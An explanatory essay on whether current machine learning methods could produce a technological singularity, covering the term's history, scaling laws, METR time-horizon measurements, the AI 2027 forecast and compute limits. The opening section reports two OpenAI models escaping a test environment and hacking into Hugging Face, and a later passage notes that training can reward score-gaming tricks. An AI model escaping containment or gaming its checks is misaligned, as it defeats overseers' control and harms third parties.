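# Can Current Machine Learning Methods Lead to a Technological Singularity?

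## What a singularity is, and what "current methods" means

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and progress becomes too fast for people to predict or steer. Mathematicians, novelists and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether it will happen.

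The episode came out on July 25. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it, had already written "We are in the Singularity" on X, under a post that included the break-in among recent advances.

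The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, answered that as far as he knew, none of the executives making such claims had defined the word. He tried the definitions he could find and argued that the world meets none of them. People can still switch the systems off, and nobody has merged with a computer. For a bet 18 months earlier, he had listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current systems could do at most two.

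Marcus is right that the executives mean different things by "singularity". *AI singularity explained*, by Harsh Shivam, collects the year's statements. In March Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that human-level AI had effectively arrived, which is different from claiming a singularity. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and called current progress a dress rehearsal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own remark, since Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

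### Where the word comes from

In physics, a singularity is a place where the equations stop giving usable answers. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay on the 2026 debate, explains that the equations for the curvature of spacetime no longer make sense at the extreme gravity inside a black hole, and compares this to dividing by zero.

The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word "singularity" to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology changing human life faster and faster, so that history seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Von Neumann appears to have meant very fast ordinary progress, without a superhuman mind driving it.

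The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965). He began the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000.

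The famous passage leaves out a step that the argument needs. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and the next improvement may be harder to find. If successive generations improve on their predecessors by 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than the one before it, but the total improvement levels off at about 21 percent. For an explosion, the designers' skill has to grow faster than the difficulty of the work. Most of the later dispute about runaway growth is over whether it would.

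*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its modern name. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Unlike von Neumann, he considered superhuman intelligence essential to it; without that, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches. He listed four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" along with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He would be surprised, he concluded from the steady progress of computer hardware, if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

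Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware performance would level off because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep improving it. There would be very powerful machines, but none would "wake up", and people might remember the period as a golden age.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), the book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. Such a merger was only one of Vinge's four routes, but Kurzweil treated it as the singularity itself and placed it about sixteen years after human-level AI.

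Altman uses the term more loosely. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that "the takeoff has started" but described what existed as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one. Altman noted that the larval version differs from a system that updates its own code entirely by itself. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reported that on the podcast he described progress along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. That is closer to von Neumann's accelerating history than to Vinge's superhuman minds. It is also hard to test, because any new capability can be counted as further evidence that the singularity is under way.

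The philosopher Nick Bostrom has partly defended the vagueness. He told Business Insider, in remarks that The Week reprinted in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that a traveler falling into a black hole crosses the point of no return without noticing. People inside a singularity might not notice either. But he saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in present systems.

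### The three parts of a singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad follows a 2012 volume edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues in saying that any singularity hypothesis must name a quantity and claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a break in human history.

The usual quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems. It has no agreed unit, so researchers use proxies, such as scores on sets of tests or the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A proxy can rise quickly while general intelligence rises slowly, or the reverse.

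"Accelerating" growth can be exponential or hyperbolic. It is exponential if intelligence I, however measured, improves at a speed proportional to itself: dI/dt = rI. Each doubling then takes as long as the last. Thorstad points out that this can be slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years; with a doubling every two years, it takes twenty. Growth is hyperbolic if smarter systems also raise r, so that dI/dt = kI². Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite time, t = 1/(kI₀), where I₀ is the starting level. Mathematicians call that point a singularity. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before then, but most models of an intelligence explosion are of this general kind. In one of Bostrom's, by Thorstad's account, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by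 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis usually have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The philosopher David Chalmers considers one at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such a machine would easily qualify as a superintelligence, if the word means AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a much lower bar. It means AI that does nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as a skilled person.

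By this standard Altman's remark is incomplete. He asserted the growth without saying which quantity was growing, and he gave little weight to the break, since his gentle singularity begins while people are still in charge and daily life looks normal.

### How developers make and run a 2026 system

Skeptics and believers both make claims about "current methods", a phrase that covers more than many people assume. The most capable systems of 2026, called frontier models, are trained in a sequence of steps, and they learn different things in each.

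Current methods start with a neural network, a very long mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the parameters are random, so the output is noise.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect an enormous body of text, and usually images and other data too, and split it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of Kenya is" and the network gave "Nairobi" a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7. If it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. An algorithm then calculates how each parameter contributed to the penalty and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Over trillions of tokens,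 the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help to predict text. Scaling means using the same method with more parameters, data and computation.

A network that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. It does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on human judgments about which of two answers is better.

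The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The model is given a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with automatic tests, and produces many attempts. A program scores them, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely and the steps in the worse ones less likely. No person has to show the model how to solve the problem, and the model can arrive at methods that appear nowhere in its training text. In pretraining, by contrast, the target is always something that already exists in the data. Reinforcement learning of this kind works best where checking is easy, as it is for proofs and programs. It is much harder to score whether a research project was worth starting. Training can also reward tricks that earn a high score without solving the problem.

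Training produces a model, and running that model involves two more ingredients. One is long reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate work before it answers, sometimes many thousands of tokens. In this work it tries approaches, checks them and abandons those that fail. More computation at this stage often produces a better answer from the same parameters.

The other is the harness, the software around the model. A model on its own only produces tokens. The harness treats some of those tokens as commands to run a search, execute a program or open a file. It carries them out, adds the results to the model's input and lets the model continue. It can also keep notes between sessions, restart a failed attempt or run several copies of the model on parts of one job. An AI "agent" generally means a model inside a loop like this. The same model can do much better or worse in a different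 harness, so a test score measures the model and harness together.

Using a model does not normally change its parameters. A system that spends a week on a project can consult its notes, but its network is the same as when training ended. It lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to learn from experience in a lasting way after training. Bostrom compares working with present systems to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

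"Current methods" means large networks that are trained on data, then by reinforcement learning, and run with long reasoning and tools. Some critics address something narrower, often text prediction alone, and an argument against pretraining may or may not apply to the other parts. What counts as "current" also changes from year to year.

The related term "prosaic" AGI sets a looser boundary. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), used it in 2016 for advanced AI that developers might build without learning anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. A better network design or a cleverer source of training problems would still be prosaic, even if nobody uses it today. Christiano thought AGI could conceivably come this way, though he was not forecasting it. He thought researchers should prepare for the possibility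 because they might not learn how to make such a system safe by building it. Vinge had made a similar guess in 1993, that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers, who would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

### Methods, runaway and timing

The question of whether current methods can lead to a singularity combines three questions, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

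The methods question is whether the package above, scaled up and refined, can reach human-level AI. The runaway question is whether AI at that level would set off an intelligence explosion or be a very useful technology that improves at a pace people can follow. Answering yes to one does not settle the other. Using AI to speed up AI research could lead to either outcome, because the speed-up might compound or might only offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. Money is already going into speeding up AI research this way. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is leaving with several top researchers to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to accelerate machine-learning research and eventually automate it, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

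Timing is another separate question. It covers both when a runaway, which people in the field call takeoff, would begin and how long it would last. Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it takes months or years. These are separate predictions, so a person can expect a slow takeoff that starts next year or a fast one that starts in 2080.

Dates aside, someone's answer about current methods doesn't determine their answer about runaway progress. Each of the four combinations has supporters, though few supporters fit theirs perfectly.

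Altman is the obvious example of someone who thinks present methods suffice and expects a runaway. In a 2025 essay, he wrote that the scientific insights behind the systems of that time would carry the field very far, and that takeoff had already begun. But he expects a gentle runaway, and Fortune (2025) put him in the slow or "slowish" takeoff camp.

Huang comes close to holding that current methods can produce AGI but that no runaway growth will follow. He said in March that AGI has effectively arrived, which would mean that current methods were enough to produce it. Yet he has also dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up". He dismisses the idea more than he argues against it, and he has a commercial interest because he sells the chips. Thorstad does argue against it. He grants, only for the sake of discussion, that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts the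 growth that is supposed to follow.

Other people expect a runaway even though they think present methods will fail. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like designs, argued in 2025 that large language models will not reach superintelligence, but that a learning method closer to the brain's could, and that it would then go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly. He puts this development years or decades away, so "soon" fits him only loosely. Vinge's position was similar. He thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was probably "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI, and he still expected the event by 2030. Today's methods did not yet exist for him to judge, but his forecast shows that a singularity need not depend on any one technique.

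Marcus has long held that language models lack something essential, and he also doubts that there will be any single moment that later generations call the Singularity. He allows that superintelligence may come someday, though most likely not this decade, and that it could escape human control if work on safety does not improve a great deal.

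## The case that current methods are enough

People who think current methods are enough usually argue from a track record, without claiming to know how intelligence works. One family of methods has produced more capable systems as developers gave it more computation, and proponents see no particular reason why the next few increases should fail to do the same.

In his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Altman summarized the record as "deep learning worked". He was more exact in "Three Observations" (2025), where he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so every tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by the same amount. Altman expected the economic value of each equal increase to rise so steeply that investors would keep paying, even as the expense grew.

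Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and co-wrote an early paper on scaling in 2020, described a future model in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, and a company could run millions of copies of it. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. In a podcast interview that autumn, he said that extending the curves by eye pointed to 2026 or 2027, and that he was running out of convincing reasons why progress would stop before then.

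According to R&D World, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected to have it within a couple of years. The AGI he described would handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more detailed version in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He measured progress in factors of ten. He estimated that between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, developers increased the computation in a training run by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, while better algorithms contributed a smaller gain. His third source of progress was "unhobbling", or removing handicaps, for instance by letting a model reason before it answers. By extending all three trends to the end of 2027, he projected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4,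 which he likened to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He said that believing in AGI by 2027 only required believing in straight lines on a graph, and he called that date "strikingly plausible".

An argument from straight lines can fail in two ways. The line can bend, or it can track the wrong quantity.

### What scaling laws predict

One of the best-studied lines is the one for prediction error. Researchers call a network's average penalty in pretraining the loss. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the results:

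L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and endless data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite text. A and B set the size of those two terms, while a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, later found problems with the fit and published different constants, so these values are more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

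The DeepMind team tested its findings by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times as much computation allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. With that increase, the two error terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls by 4 percent to about 1.86. The typical probability that the network assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4 to 15.5 percent.

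The same step looks better when measured against the floor E, because it removed 29 percent of the error that scaling can remove. Another tenfold step would remove a similar share of what was left. Because of this regularity, companies can predict a model's loss from much smaller training runs, so they will commit money to the full run before they know what the model can do.

They can't predict its abilities in the same way. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. The formula can't be used to tell whether a small fall in loss comes from slightly better guesses about commas or from a large improvement on the few tokens that depend on following an argument, such as the last line of a proof.

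Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post in which the company released the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose, so the losses are lower than Chinchilla's. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could use step-by-step reasoning productively. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

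Marcus has long argued that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature. Moore's law, the steady doubling of components on a chip, was also an observation, and R&D World quotes him as saying it "ran out". He cites the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in 2025 as a sign that scaling was fading.

OpenAI's data give him some support for those years but none for the period since. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka took the release as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining still yields gains. Pachocki credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research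 and investment in computation, and less to help from AI.

The evidence comes from one company and one kind of text. A developer that trained on more code would lower its loss on code without necessarily predicting anything else better. OpenAI also doesn't know where the floor, E, lies for its sample. Pachocki argues that the loss will fall more slowly near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening curve would be compatible with rapid progress, and the loss could no longer settle the argument with Marcus.

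### A second route through checkable tasks

OpenAI's products kept improving during the flat years in its data. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), so most of the improvement between them must have come after pretraining. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is the main explanation.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a pretrained model by rewarding it for correct final answers in the required format, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. On a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. During training, the model learned to write longer solutions and recheck its steps.

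Believers in current methods saw this as a route that does not depend on finding more human text. A program can generate new problems and mark the answers, so more computers can produce more training signal. Brockman argues that the two routes also help each other, because a better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes while it practices. Over the same number of attempts, a model that solves one problem in ten receives a hundred times as many useful rewards as one that solves one in a thousand.

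Researchers disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning creates. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. That suggests the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. A team at Nvidia then trained a model for much longer on a wider mix of puzzles, and it solved some that the original model never did, even with many attempts. Pachocki's own description is closer to the Tsinghua result, since he treats reinforcement learning as a way to draw out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. If he is right, how far reinforcement learning can improve a model depends on its pretraining.

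Josh You of Epoch AI also pointed out in 2025 that reinforcement learning could not keep scaling up so quickly. Developers could increase its computation tenfold within months because it had used a small share of all training computation. Once it uses a large share, its computation can grow only as fast as the total. Part of the progress after 2024 may therefore have come from a one-time increase.

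Some work cannot be graded by a program. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Supporters of current methods can answer that much of AI research consists of code and measurable experiments, which suit training on automatically graded tasks. But someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and it can take months to learn whether the choice was good.

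### How much computation would be enough?

Even if the trends continue, they will lead to human-level AI soon only if it is not too far beyond current systems. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative AI, one that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, using 2020 algorithms. She assumed that existing methods would work at some scale, and her estimate covers only how large that scale is.

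Nobody could measure how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, so Cotra estimated it by comparison with biology. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches adulthood in about 10^9 seconds, so learning from birth to adulthood takes about 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10^41. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed networks of roughly brain-like size, trained as networks then had to be. The middle of her combined range was roughly 10^35. Assuming cheaper chips, better algorithms and rising budgets, she estimated that transformative AI would arrive in about 2050. Two years later she moved her date to about 2040.

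Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built on this in 2023. His best guess, again assuming 2020 algorithms, was that AI able to do every cognitive task people do would require 10^36 operations, and that AI able to do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would require 10^32. He then modeled how long it would take to go from a fifth of the tasks to all of them, with AI speeding up the work on chips and software. His central estimate was about three years.

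Later training runs can be compared with both sets of figures. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25 in 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26 in 2025. Algorithms also improved. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 180 over five years, making Grok 4's training equivalent to around 10^29 operations in Cotra's units.

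That is a million times less than Cotra's middle estimate and a thousand times less than Davidson's figure for a fifth of cognitive tasks. Yet systems of about that size were already doing professional programming. Human-level AI may still require several factors of ten more computation, or the biological comparisons may set the bar too high. The low end of Cotra's range has been no better a guide. GPT-4 used about twenty times the computation of a human childhood and was not close to an adult's general competence, so a brain evidently learns more from each operation than GPT-4 did in training.

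### METR's time horizon

Since 2025, forecasters have relied less on biology and more on a chart from METR, which tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can finish rather than how intelligent they are.

METR hires skilled people, mostly programmers, to do a set of tasks and records how long each task takes them. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself runs.

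Timothy B. Lee gives the main measurements in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached 40 minutes in December 2024. GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The horizon doubled about every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. If these rates continued for a year, the slowest would multiply the horizon by about 3.6 and the fastest by about 17. Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), reads METR's November update as supporting a doubling every three to four months since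 2024.

Cotra, who now works at METR, has herself underestimated how fast AI is improving. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the pace since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her new forecasts for software "much too conservative".

By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. The hardest took people about 30 hours, and when a model solves some of the hardest tasks in a set, no harder ones remain to set an upper bound on its ability. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 hours or to 20. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly used up, and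 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on it. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. At METR's minimum wage of $50 an hour, paying one person to do one 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take part.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

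### Objections to the chart

Critics attack the chart on several grounds, and some do more damage than others.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50 percent bar. An employee who fails half the time is not much use without supervision, and METR's results look far less impressive at 80 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent.

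Marcus is right that the time horizon is much shorter at 80 percent success than at 50 percent, but the 80 percent horizon has grown at a similar rate. For Opus 4.5, the two differ by a factor of about eleven, or three and a half doublings, so at four months per doubling the 80 percent horizon is about 14 months behind. Marcus has a stronger point about 95 or 99 percent reliability, the range in which a company could stop checking the work. METR's tasks can't measure horizons well at that level, and nobody knows whether they are growing at the same rate.

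Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too tidy. A program can score every task, the surroundings rarely change while the agent works, few single mistakes are fatal, and no other agents are involved. METR rated its own tasks for messiness, and no model in the original 2025 study succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. But the study also found that models were improving about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half. Even the messier tasks, though, were quite tidy compared with office work.

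Witkin also found weaknesses in the measurements. About a third of the tasks in the main collection had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. The human times came from about three successful attempts per task. METR recruited the participants mostly through its own network and paid them by the hour, so slow work earned more, though it also paid bonuses for speed. These flaws make any single horizon uncertain, perhaps by a large factor. They less easily explain a steady rise over six years, unless later models had seen more of the solutions in training.

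The statistician William Fithian found a different distortion when he reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The jump from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within that easy range, so it overstated the progress of those years. The later rise was above that range. The horizon went from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 14 months, a little over four doublings. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, implies a doubling about every five months.

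The evidence that optimists have the most trouble explaining comes from real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79 percent) but badly at writing code for the systems that serve models to users (25 percent).

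In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam converts such figures into time horizons at 80 percent success. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favor for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's chart and a general capabilities index are 33 and 41 times higher. Naam attributes the gap to the difference between tasks that a program can grade and messy real projects.

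He concedes that exponential growth would close such a gap quickly, since a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. He bases his case on the growth rate, finding that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But five months is a short period, and success rates will understate progress if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. Even so, these data measure the work that an intelligence explosion would need AI to do, so they deserve more weight than results from a set of self-contained exercises.

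### From time horizons to an automated coder

*AI 2027* depends more on the horizon trend than any other well-known forecast does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, published the scenario with four co-authors in April 2025. It runs month by month from 2025 to a superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its pivotal event is the arrival in March 2027 of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of AI research far faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineer. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later used the term "automated coder" for a similar milestone, a system that could replace a company's whole coding staff.

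One of their two methods started from METR's estimate that the best model in March 2025 had an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. They then asked how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and how fast the horizon would grow. They disagreed about the horizon needed. If that horizon is one working year, or 2,000 hours, it is 8,000 times longer than 15 minutes. Reaching it would take about 13 doublings, and the forecast date then depends on how long the doublings take.

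| Time per doubling | Total for 13 doublings | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, constant | 91 months | October 2032 |
| 4 months, constant | 52 months | July 2029 |
| 4 months at first, each 10 percent shorter than the last | 30 months | September 2027 |
| 4 months at first, each 15 percent shorter than the last | 23 months | February 2027 |

The scenario's date depends on the length of task AI can complete doubling faster and faster. The scenario gives two reasons to expect this. First, a system that can manage a one-month project may need few new skills to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might require many. Second, AI would begin to speed up AI research.

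If each doubling takes 15 percent less time than the last, the horizon reaches infinity at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth. That date comes after 27 months, in the middle of 2027, almost regardless of where the horizon starts. Starting at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes moves the last row of the table by only two months. A critic who writes as titotal attacked the model on these grounds in June 2025. The assumption that doubling times shrink largely determined the date, and there was not yet enough data to distinguish shrinking doubling times from ordinary exponential growth.

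Later readings are at least compatible with the fast rows. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at about 4 hours on the 80 percent chart. That is four doublings in roughly a year, slightly quicker than one every four months. But the reading is near the top of METR's range, where the error bars are widest.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have changed their dates several times. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028. The year 2027 was closer to the one he thought most likely, and some of his co-authors expected later dates. In December 2025 they released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier. By November Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 after all", in a statement quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly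 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He and others were reacting to METR's finding that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November revision but not its size. He puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also notes that small differences in the assumed acceleration change the forecast date a lot. That may explain why these forecasts have shifted by years within months.

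Early in 2026, the AI 2027 team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. On the measures they could quantify, AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive about 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in early 2028. Even with that delay, the forecast would be much closer than the expectations of people who thought the whole idea absurd. Williams adds that an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, written in 2021 and covering the years to 2026, has held up surprisingly well.

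### Data, power, chips and money

Epoch AI examined four physical limits on scaling in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4, as large an increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Electric power was the tightest limit, allowing about 2 × 10^29 operations for a training run spread over several sites. Chip supply would allow about 9 × 10^29, limited by how quickly factories for advanced packaging and fast memory can expand. Data would allow about 2 × 10^30, though the range for that estimate is very wide. The loosest limit was the time signals take to move through a huge network of chips, which would allow perhaps 3 × 10^31.

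In a 2025 study with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch projected that the largest single training run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Developers can build gas turbines and solar farms next to a data center, so the obstacles are cost and permits more than physics, but developers have to wait for both permits and turbines.

Data could matter more than Epoch's ranking suggests. Under the scaling formula, with Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 800 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text, allowing for some repetition, is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. To scale further, developers would have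 to use images and video, AI-generated text, or more reinforcement learning. Epoch's higher limit for data assumes that some of these substitutes work. They clearly do for mathematics and code, but there is less evidence that they do for subjects where answers can't be readily checked.

Money may run out before any physical input. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues, writing with Epoch, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Budgets can't grow at that rate for long before they take up a noticeable share of the world economy. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that much of the recent pace came from one-time gains, as companies went from spending millions to spending billions. He expected either AGI by about the end of the decade or much slower progress afterward.

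If Epoch's run takes place in 2030 and algorithms keep improving at the estimated rate, it will be equivalent to about 7 × 10^33 operations with 2020 methods, the unit Cotra and Davidson use. That is well above Davidson's estimate for a fifth of cognitive tasks, but only about a fifteenth of Cotra's middle estimate and 1/150 of Davidson's estimate for all tasks. On these assumptions, human-level AI by 2030 is possible but far from assured.

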